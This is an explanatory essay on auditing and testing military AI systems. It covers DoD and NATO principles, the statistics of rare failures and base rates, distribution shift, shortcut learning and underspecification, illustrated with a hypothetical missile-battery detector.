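# Auditability of military AI models and data, and the limits of verifying performance alone

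## What is auditability, and how does it differ from testing?

Auditability is the set of properties of a system and its records that let people who didn't build it check claims about it. For a military AI system, those claims include how often it gives the right answer, where the training data came from, who labelled it, which version of the model is in use, and who judged it fit for use. Testing is narrower because it measures only the system's outputs. A test team gives the system inputs, compares its outputs with known answers, and reports a figure such as a detection rate. Armed forces usually decide whether to accept an AI system based on such figures.

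They now make that decision often. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) puts the US Department of Defense's fiscal 2026 portfolio for autonomy and AI at $13.4 billion. The department had reported 378 separate uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

### How a model gets into a military system

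Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, so a patient reader of the source code can work out why the program behaved as it did. This is also true of older, rule-based AI, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats as "just software" with no testing problems of its own.

In machine learning, by contrast, developers choose an architecture, which fixes how numbers flow from input to output, and fill it with adjustable numbers called weights. They run many examples through it, and an algorithm compares the outputs with the correct ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. After enough rounds, the weights encode a procedure that nobody wrote. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights and a large language model billions, and a single weight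 rarely means anything a person could put into words.

This is supervised learning, where people supply the right answer for each example. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm finds patterns in data without such labels. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that need a sequence of choices, and the algorithm gets feedback on whether the sequence reached its goal.

Developers and testers need several separate piles of data, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) distinguishes four:

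- The training set is what the model learns from.
- The validation set comes from the same population, and developers use it to follow the learning and tune the settings.
- The test set measures the finished model. Developers and testers share it.
- The independent test set stays with the testers. It has no example in common with the other three, and it includes conditions unlike those in training.

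"Validation set" is an unlucky name, since validation means something quite different in the rest of defence testing (more on this below).

A good score for a model tested alone is limited evidence of how it will perform in the field, where it is part of a larger system. Engineers connect it to sensors, other software, a display and an operator, and they may have to compress it to fit the onboard computer, which can change how it behaves. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testers to evaluate the model again inside the complete system. It also warns that training is partly random, so running the same process twice on the same data can produce two different models.

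The systems that come out of this process fall into a few broad kinds, of which image recognition is the most established. Maven, a US project begun in 2017, identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. Targeting and decision-support systems go further and propose what to do. The best known are those the Israel Defense Forces used in Gaza to generate targets. Marijan (2025) notes in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that Israel has published little about how these systems work and denies that AI selects targets there without human involvement.

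Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets themselves, though the degree varies a lot. A European working group, in the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), gives a five-level scale. At the bottom a human picks the target and starts the attack, at the second level a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them, and at the top a program does everything once the mission has begun. (Autonomy and AI are separate ideas. Some autonomous weapons contain no machine learning at all.)

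Language models are the most recent addition to military AI. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced an AI strategy whose projects include giving its personnel generative models through the GenAI.mil platform and developing drone swarms and "battle management agents". Defense One (2026) reported that the models on offer included Grok and Google's Gemini, including at classified levels. The department had left both generative AI and reinforcement learning out of its 2024 test manual and planned to add them once test procedures for them matured.

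### Verification, validation and audit

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification is a detection rate and the check is a test, this is performance verification. Validation is checking that the system serves its intended purpose in its intended conditions. It is harder than verification because a system can meet a badly written specification without serving its purpose. Engineers call these conditions (terrain, weather, sensors, enemy behaviour) the operational design domain. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation are together called TEVV.

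An audit is a structured examination of a system, its data and its development against stated criteria, ending in a documented judgement. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that it should be independent and based on evidence. They define a system as auditable when its data, decisions and processes are available, accessible and traceable, so that such an examination is possible. A system can therefore be auditable even if nobody has audited it. An organisation can also announce an audit when the auditor will have almost nothing to examine.

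Tests and audits overlap. An auditor may well rerun a test, and test reports are among the first things an auditor would ask for. But an audit can also establish whether a test score is reliable, which the score alone can't show. For example, the independent test set must share nothing with the training set. If some test images did leak into training, the model would probably score better on them, and the leak would look like better performance. Someone who has both sets, with a record of when each image entered them, can find the leak by comparing the files.

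### Words that sound alike

People use transparency, explainability, interpretability and traceability almost interchangeably with auditability, and the specialist literature is not much more consistent. TAID Working Group members define interpretability partly as explainability, and include the origin of data under explainability. Marijan separates the two, defining interpretability as whether the people operating a system understand how it works and why it reached a decision, and explainability as having a sufficient technical account of how it arrives at its outputs.

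Transparency means that information about the system is available, though in defence it is difficult to settle who should have access. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, towards a military's own operators and commanders, from external transparency, towards other states or the public, and finds armed forces far more willing to promise the first. Traceability is the ability to follow data and events from development through use to retirement. It is probably the concept most closely related to auditability, since an auditor has little to work from without an audit trail. But a trail isn't enough if nobody outside the team may read it, or if there are no criteria for judging it.

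An Idaho court case shows that a system can be auditable even when it is not transparent to the people it affects. The state used an automated tool to allocate Medicaid benefits to adults with developmental disabilities and did not tell recipients what the formula was. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019), an examination found flawed data, statistical errors and disproportionate results for different groups, and in 2016 a judge ruled that the programme violated due process. The Board, which advises the Pentagon, was unsure whether the tool counted as AI or was just a formula, but the distinction hardly matters for this point about auditability.

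A system can offer explanations without being fully auditable. An image-recognition system might highlight the part of each picture that most affected its output, which helps an operator and is a kind of explanation. But if the supplier threw away the labelling records, no auditor could establish whether the labels were right. The highlighting may also be unreliable. One common way to explain an opaque model is to build a simpler one that imitates its outputs, and Marijan points out that the result is an approximation, which some scholars dismiss as an "ersatz understanding".

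A model does not have to be explainable to be auditable. Verma and colleagues state this explicitly, though they also count opacity among the main technical obstacles to auditing.

### Where the demand comes from

The US Department of Defense has separate principles covering the auditability and testing of AI. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists the five principles the department adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "traceable" principle calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The "reliable" principle commits the department to test systems for safety, security and effectiveness within well-defined uses. Testing a system therefore does not by itself satisfy the "traceable"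 principle.

The wording came from the Defense Innovation Board, with one change. The Board wanted "technical experts" to have the understanding, and the department wrote "relevant personnel", which could include commanders and operators, though neither version mentions an auditor.

The Board was more specific about what the trail should contain. During development, it wanted design documents and data sources to reach the appropriate people in the department. It also recommended "datasheets", standard forms on which a dataset's makers record why and how they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and its intended uses. For systems in the field, it suggested logs of who used them and for what purpose, reviews after each deployment, and automatic probing with hypothetical cases to catch bias or brittleness. It admitted that small systems at the front may lack the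 storage for all this.

NATO followed in 2021 with six principles, among them "explainability and traceability". Member states committed to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. Reliability, which covers testing, is again a separate principle. But NATO separates traceability from testing less clearly than the American text does, because it also puts verification and validation mechanisms under traceability and mentions datasets only in the principle on bias. A government could cite this wording to argue that testing its systems meets the commitment. NATO restated the six principles when it revised its strategy to cover generative AI. A NATO review board is responsible for putting them into practice, and its planned products include a certification standard.

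It is unclear how much weight the American principle still carries. Defense One reported that the January 2026 strategy's section on responsible AI is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to GAO, the strategy stresses speed and directs the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. But in October 2026, GAO still described the department's responsible-AI approach as implementing the 2020 principles.

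The principle had little support in procurement guidance even before that. Lugo and Davis took an imaginary AI programme and a conventional software programme through the planning stage of the department's main route for buying software, and noted at each step whether the official guidance included instructions for the programme office. It consistently did for modular development and general cybersecurity, but it was weaker or missing for governing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and handling declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but a programme office would have to find them itself.

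### A detector of missile batteries

Suppose an air force wants a reconnaissance drone that finds anti-aircraft missile batteries before crewed aircraft come within range. A supplier trains an image-recognition model on labelled aerial photographs. In flight, the model marks suspected batteries and gives each a score. An operator on the ground reviews the marked images and sends some of them to the staff who choose targets, which puts the system at the second level of the European scale. The model passes the test set in the contract, which requires it to find 95% of the batteries in a set of test images and keep false alarms within a limit.

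The drone is invented, but a similar real system works from satellite images. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network trained on 101 known missile sites in China. The network was then used to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China that contained 16 known sites and none of the training examples. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, it recognised 99.0% of the sites and 99.8% of the non-sites.

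In the actual search it found all 16 sites, on a list of 354 candidates. The other 338 were false alarms. Nothing had gone wrong with the network. A search cuts the landscape into millions of small overlapping images, nearly all of them empty, and even a tiny error rate adds up. (The team then trained further detectors for parts of a site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles, and by combining them removed more than 85% of the errors.)

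Here is what someone could audit in the drone's case, beyond the 95%:

- The data. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists what an audit should identify: the source, the collection conditions, the labelling process, the preprocessing, the dataset versions and any synthetic data. An auditor of the drone would want to know if the photographs include snow, camouflage nets and decoys. The choice of negative examples matters as much. Cannaday and colleagues took theirs for whole sites from points five kilometres north, south, east and west of each one. For the missile detector they also tried adding similar-looking objects to the negatives, and its hit rate in cross-validation fell from 99.8% to 97.4%.
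- The labels. Somebody decided that a blurred shape was a launcher and not a fuel truck. Who was it, on what evidence, and what happened when two labellers disagreed?
- The model. An auditor could check that the weights on the drone are the ones the testers tested. One method the TAID Working Group lists is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, after training and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use.
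- The surrounding software. Someone has to set the score above which the system reports a battery, and rules for merging neighbouring detections. In the Chinese search these were a threshold of 0.9 and a radius of 300 metres. Changing either changes what the operator sees, with the model untouched.
- The operators' use of it. People who wade through false alarms all day tire of them, and may start to wave detections through or ignore them. They may also put the detector to work on something its makers never had in mind, say finding artillery.
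- The decision to field it. Someone chose 95% as good enough, accepted the test as a fair one, and set limits on where the drone may fly, or didn't.

A sceptic can fairly argue that once a system passes its tests, there is not much left to check. The commander wants batteries found, the detector finds them, and hardly anyone asks how a working radar was developed. On this view, the six items are paperwork, and any that matter will eventually show up in a good enough test.

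The argument depends heavily on that proviso, and the Department of Defense guidebook gives reasons to doubt it. The guidebook states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data, so it is harder to generalise from particular tests. Even perfect tests would also leave some of the questions in the list unanswered, such as who accepted the risk and on what grounds, because those questions are not about the detector's performance.

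## How much can testing show about a military AI system?

Suppose that no test images leaked into the missile-battery detector's training data, the labels were right, nobody tampered with the model, and it did not rely on a shortcut such as the access roads around a battery. Its test score would still support less than it seems to, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### Counting clean trials

A test of modest size can measure moderate rates. If the detector finds 380 of 400 batteries in a fair sample of images, its true detection rate in those conditions is probably around 93% to 97%. That is precise enough to choose between two suppliers, or to reject a system that falls well short of its contract.

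Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Say an autonomous weapon might mistake a bus for a launcher, and its buyer wants that to happen less than once in 10,000 encounters with a bus. Let p be the unknown probability of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

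(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

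At ten live trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years, and every trial would have to succeed. A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the buyer would need about 47,000 trials to reach the same bound.

A system that completes 300 trials without a failure may fail far less than 1% of the time, or nearly 1% of the time. The test results are consistent with either, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate.

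The same arithmetic applies to every subset of a test. If 20 of the 400 battery images show snow and the detector gets all 20 right, its miss rate in snow could still be as high as 14%. A large test set can therefore provide very little evidence about the conditions a commander cares about most.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same conditions as real use, and that the system's failure rate stays the same. War is hard on each assumption:

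- Military test data often come in clumps. A drone's video might supply 30,000 frames from 100 flights, but frames from one flight share the same light, terrain and sensor. In the worst case, where all the frames from a flight succeed or fail together, the team has 100 trials and not 30,000, and the bound is 3%.
- The enemy picks the conditions. Nobody on a test range gains from finding the detector's weak spot, but in a war somebody does, and will go on using whatever works. A failure that came up once in 10,000 trials could then come up every day.
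- The system changes too, because sensors degrade and developers retrain models. Each retrained model is, strictly, a new one with no trials to its name.

The people responsible for military AI accept much of this. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, rules out exhaustive testing, as does the department's test guidebook. It adds that testers can need more data than they can feasibly collect.

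### When real targets are rare

A detector's score also depends on the objects it examines. Detectors are usually described by their sensitivity (the share of real targets they mark) and their specificity (the share of other objects they correctly leave alone). Suppose a detector scores 99% on both, which would look excellent in a test report, and is then flown over an area where it examines 100,000 objects, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real target.

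| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other objects | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. The detector performed as it did in the test, but there are so many harmless objects that false alarms on 1% of them outnumber the targets ten to one. The share of correct alarms was even lower, under 5%, in the search for missile sites in south-east China.

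The same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms on a test set made up half of targets, but in about 92% over an area where 1 object in 10 is a target. So a buyer who knows the sensitivity and specificity also needs to know how common targets will be to work out how likely an alarm is to be right. That proportion depends on the battlefield, so the supplier can't measure it in a laboratory.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, does not reveal the problem. It is 99% in the table, but a "detector" that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a terrorism-prediction model that always predicts no attack and is almost perfectly accurate. The guidebook recommends looking at precision (the share of alarms that are right, here 9%) and recall (another name for sensitivity). It also warns that both measures ignore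 the objects the system correctly left alone, which may matter to the mission, and that testers need to ask the troops how they would trade one kind of error against the other.

Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. For a reconnaissance drone whose operator checks each marked image, eleven alarms per real battery may be tolerable, and is certainly better than searching 100,000 objects by eye. For a weapon that attacks whatever it marks, the same ratio would be catastrophic. The designers would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless objects to about 1 in 9,000 for nine in ten alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require testing about 27,000 harmless objects without a single false alarm.

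A second detector could remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same 99% figures, it would confirm about 98 real targets and 10 false alarms out of the 1,098 alarms, raising precision from 9% to about 91%. Recent evidence on commercial models suggests that assuming unrelated mistakes is often optimistic.

### Right once, and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, a basic version and three close variants. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, ran each question six times on each model and calculated two scores. The usual score is the chance of a correct answer on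 a single try. The stricter one is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the stricter consistency measure, they averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in the first score could become large ones in the second. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

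Some drop is inevitable because even a small error rate compounds over 16 tries, but the drop was smaller than chance would predict. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 60% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

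Running the same test image a thousand times mostly measures how the detector handles that image, so a tester learns more from a thousand different images. Models from different suppliers also tend to make the same errors. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while models rarely failed the other three questions. An armed force that bought a second model from a rival company as a cross-check might find that it fails in the same cases as the first.

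These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, let alone in military use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they gave the models no tools. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 91% of the basic versions right. But the kind of error matters for military buyers. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. When the team cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision. Armies deliberately hide things, and in 16% of the failures the team examined, the model had misread something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.

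### Batteries camouflaged overnight

TAID Working Group members, writing for the European Defence Agency, give a hypothetical case very similar to the missile-battery detector. An AI system on a fighter aircraft recognises anti-aircraft batteries. Its model has learned to treat vegetation as background, so when the enemy covers the batteries with vegetation during the night, the system begins to miss them.

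This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The original test was sound, but its 95% result applied only to batteries without branches on them.

The US Air Force had a real case similar to this, though it is several years old and today's models are much stronger. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on an experimental target-recognition program that had worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. Its confidence was still about 90%, so an operator who relied on that figure would have had no warning that accuracy had dropped.

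Camouflage is worse than a new sensor in one respect, because the user may not know anything has changed. Somebody can spot a false alarm by looking at the image and seeing a fuel truck. But a missed battery produces no image to look at, so the air force may learn about it only from another source, such as a radar warning or the loss of an aircraft.

The Working Group describes pressure to retrain the model before the next mission, perhaps the following day, which may leave too little time to repeat the whole original approval process. Suppose reconnaissance provides 60 confirmed images of camouflaged batteries by midnight. The developers train on half of them and keep the other half for the test. If the new model finds all 30, it could still miss up to 10% of camouflaged batteries by the rule of three, and even that assumes other crews use similar branches as camouflage. The testers also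 need to check that the model hasn't become worse at finding uncamouflaged batteries or started marking thickets as batteries.

The commander then has a choice between a detector that is known to be failing, one that has had a few hours of testing, and none at all. It is not obvious that the hastily tested one is the wrong choice. The Working Group wants the approval authorities to help formalise this trade-off between safety and the needs of the mission, but it says that the methods for doing so still have to be invented. (How to requalify an updated model is partly a question for technical standards.)

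### Scarce data and simulated wars

Developers should put camouflaged batteries in the training and test sets from the start, and a good test team would insist on it. But they can include only what they have thought of and can obtain. Examples of an adversary's newest equipment in its wartime configuration are almost inevitably scarce, and peacetime exercises show only how that adversary behaves when it isn't under attack. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), says that models in use are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data.

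When real-world tests are scarce, testers usually turn to simulation. A simulator can put branches on 10,000 virtual batteries in every season, and can stage engagements too dangerous or too crowded to fly. It can also find unusual combinations of conditions in which the system fails. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board proposed simulating thousands of cases, then running real-world tests to confirm that the simulated and real behaviour match at the extremes. The Department of Defense guidebook quotes this advice.

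The guidebook supports this approach but describes several difficulties. To simulate the whole system faithfully, testers need its actual software, running on the intended processors and receiving realistic sensor inputs in real time, since anything less may miss important failures. The government must therefore have bought the rights to that software. Small timing errors can change the simulated behaviour. Machine-learning models can also react to image features that no human would notice or think to simulate. For example, a virtual battery may look convincing to a person but differ from a real one in some texture that affects the model's output.

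Somebody therefore has to check the simulator against reality, which requires live data. According to the guidebook, live data usually cover a small part of the conditions of interest. Statistical methods can extend these data somewhat, but not to conditions where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Those are the conditions for which the testers most wanted a simulator. Thirty thousand simulated runs without a failure might take an afternoon on a computer cluster, and they would establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in the simulated world. How much of that result carries over to the real world is a matter of engineering judgement, because the rule of three applies only to the simulated runs.

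### The detector and the people who use it

The trials so far tested only the machine. Pentagon test guidance describes a "performance iceberg", in which correctness is only the visible part. Much of the rest involves the people who use the system. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires testers to assess response time and ease of use, whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also covers whether users can still interpret the system's actions when it operates outside the conditions it was built for, as in the camouflage problem.

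A human-machine team can score well below its AI component. In the earlier example, 99 of the detector's 1,098 alarms were real targets. If a tired operator wrongly dismisses one in ten of those targets, the team finds 89 of the 100 batteries, although the detector still scores 99%. In the extreme case, the component contributes nothing. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier trials in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, which no accuracy figure for the assistant would have predicted.

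Speed has the same problem. In the US Air Force's DASH-2 exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025), human staff and AI tools each planned how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes. The AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate, but not all of them would have worked. A commander needs to know how long it takes to get a working plan and confirm that it works. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 50 minutes, and the eight seconds spent generating them hardly matter. If the faults are easy to spot, the tools could still save a lot of time overall.

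People can also raise the team's score above the machine's. An operator who knows that the enemy has been cutting branches may look twice at a suspicious thicket. This is one reason not to reject a system over a mediocre component score, but it is a weak basis for approval unless testers have watched real operators do it. The TAID Working Group notes that designers often make the human the main backup without checking that the person can cope when bored, tired or overloaded. It proposes evaluating whether the human and the machine can understand, predict and direct each other. It also doubts that anyone could afford to test human-machine teams in every operational context, and wants computer models of the teams to fill the gap, though those models would also need checking against reality.

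### What tests do well, and how to get more from them

These limits don't justify less testing. The Air Force knows about the drop to 25% because testers tried a second sensor, and about the unworkable plans because it ran an exercise. Tests are much better at exposing problems than at proving there are none, since one clear failure can refute a claim that thousands of successes would support but not prove.

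Tests are also good for comparing systems. If two versions of the detector face the same images, the difference between their scores is informative even when neither score would predict performance in combat. Tests can also find frequent failures with little effort and show how performance falls as fog thickens or range increases. A supplier who knows the customer will run an independent test has a reason to be careful.

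Staging helps because each kind of test covers something the last one couldn't. American practice traditionally separates developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its technical specification, from operational testing, which puts it in the hands of representative troops in conditions as close to combat as possible. The first is mostly verification and the second is closer to validation. The Working Group's European scheme has six phases:

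1. setting the objectives and requirements
2. acquiring data and training the model
3. simulation and controlled tests
4. field tests and live exercises
5. refining the system with the results and users' feedback
6. final validation before deployment

Suppose the detector went through all six. Simulation could show that it fails below a certain sun angle, and the team could then spend its few expensive flights at dawn and dusk instead of spreading them evenly. A live exercise with an opposing force that can hide its batteries however it likes would be better still. It would include some of the adversary behavior that an ordinary test set leaves out, though an exercise opponent has less time and less at stake than a real one.

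The Department of Defense manual also describes a useful way to assess the test itself. Testers can calculate how similar the test data are to the training data and how well they match the expected operating environment. A 95% score on images almost identical to the training set deserves less weight than a 90% score on varied ones. The manual also calls for the independent test set to grow over time, so last night's camouflaged batteries would become part of next month's test.

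Once the system is in service, the manual calls for timely detection of changes in the incoming data, automatic alerts, and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. One common monitoring technique compares the statistics of recent inputs with those of the training and test data. This works even when nobody knows the right answers. It should catch a move from desert to forest, but it may well miss a few branches on a few batteries, because the landscape as a whole looks the same.

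Use in the field also provides more trials than any test budget could pay for, under the conditions that matter. But these trials count as evidence only if someone can find out what was really there, which may be impossible after a strike or a brief overflight. Developers of self-driving cars have an easier time. According to the National Academies, some of them record the moments when the software's choice differs from the human driver's, send the data back, and retrain the software. A military version would need sensors that record usable data and a link to send it home, but most commercial tools are designed for a fast, constant connection that front-line units often won't have. The Academies suggest doing some of the retraining and retesting in the field, which would require computing power and trained people there too.

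Kapusta and colleagues argue that any declaration that an AI system is fit for use should depend on repeating these checks periodically and whenever something important changes. On that view, the detector's 95% result is valid only for a limited time, and the enemy's actions can affect how long.

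## What can a good test score hide?

Suppose nearly every battery in the missile-battery detector's photographs stands beside a freshly bulldozed access road. One model might rely on the launchers and another on the roads, and both could find 95% of the batteries in the test images. But they would behave very differently over a forest with hidden launchers or over a building site. The air force can't tell from the score alone which model it has bought.

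### Shortcuts

This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that merely appears alongside the target. If the launcher and the road predict the label equally well, nothing in the training algorithm makes the model rely on the launcher rather than the road.

People usually illustrate the problem with a story about tanks. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network had learned to detect whether the day was sunny. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects versions going back to 1992 but reports finding no original source for any of them. The versions differ on whether the clue was the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. The story most likely began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The essay recommends using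 real examples instead, and there are good ones in medicine.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

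The likely explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would score 0.861. They also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

The pneumonia network's score at each hospital separately gives the shortcut away. It was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, both far below 0.931. The combined test contained many pairs of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, and the network could rank those correctly by recognising the hospital. So it was probably about as good at reading lungs in Indiana as anywhere else, and the 0.931 had been too flattering from the start. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its true score could lie anywhere from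 about 0.75 to 0.89.)

Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation with training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals that supplied the training data. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the network's score at those two hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

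Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can take a shortcut and identify collapsed lungs by detecting the drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell when researchers excluded images with drains. A model that relies on drains would be least useful for patients who have not yet been diagnosed. An air force could make a similar mistake by training its detector only on batteries that its analysts had already found, since those may be the easiest to spot.

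Military data have this problem too. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that scored 99.1% on it. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

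That result shows that the ground contains enough information for a network to score well without using the vehicle, though a network given the whole image might not rely on it. Two other results suggest that networks do. In an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, although some of that fall may have occurred because images without a background differ from those it was trained on. Shaya also trained a network on two simple scenes from a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicles. It scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8% on three cluttered ones. A network given only the vehicles scored 30.8% on the cluttered scenes, so reliance on the background explains a small part of the first network's drop in accuracy.

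Shaya repeated the MSTAR experiment with a second model, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Both models scored 99.1% on the full images, but the second scored 79.2% with the vehicle removed. A buyer comparing products by their standard scores could easily miss this difference. Training and test images in MSTAR have closely matching backgrounds, which normally hides a network's reliance on them, according to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023).

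Gaps in training data can also lead a model to learn a misleading shortcut. Shaya trained a network on images of all but a few vehicles from a new viewing angle. Its accuracy on the omitted vehicles from that angle was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without any images from that angle. The network mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen from that angle, presumably because it had learned to use the angle itself as a clue. An air force with many drone images of its own vehicles and few of the enemy's could have the same problem.

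More testing can expose a shortcut if the testers separate the feature from the target, for example by photographing batteries without roads and roads without batteries. Inspecting the data can also expose one. In Zech's study, a simple count of pneumonia cases by hospital would have revealed a warning sign. An auditor with access to the model can check which parts of an image most affect the model's output.

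All these checks depend on somebody suspecting the right feature, and nobody can list everything that accompanies a battery. Shaya's approach partly avoids this problem because it removes the target and tests whether the score stays high, whatever the clue is. A buyer without the training data can run a weaker version by erasing the launchers from some test images and checking whether the detector still reports batteries.

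### Models that differ only by chance

Two models trained in the same way on the same data can also differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called the cause underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The process returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, and some may fail in conditions where others work.

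The team, mostly from Google, trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

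D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a more practical case. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies were almost identical in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy on the four familiar cameras, but they differed clearly on the fifth. A routine drone upgrade could also give the missile-battery detector a new camera.

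Later research has both qualified and confirmed this result, which came from 2020 models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models and found that models that scored higher on the original test usually also scored higher under new conditions, including on satellite images. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for one set of tissue images. The two findings are compatible. Replacing a 70% model with a 90% model will probably help in new conditions too, but the score is a poor way to choose among models that all get 90%.

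Models with better test scores generally also do better under new conditions, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse this trend. Labels made in a hurry from blurred reconnaissance images are likely to be noisy.

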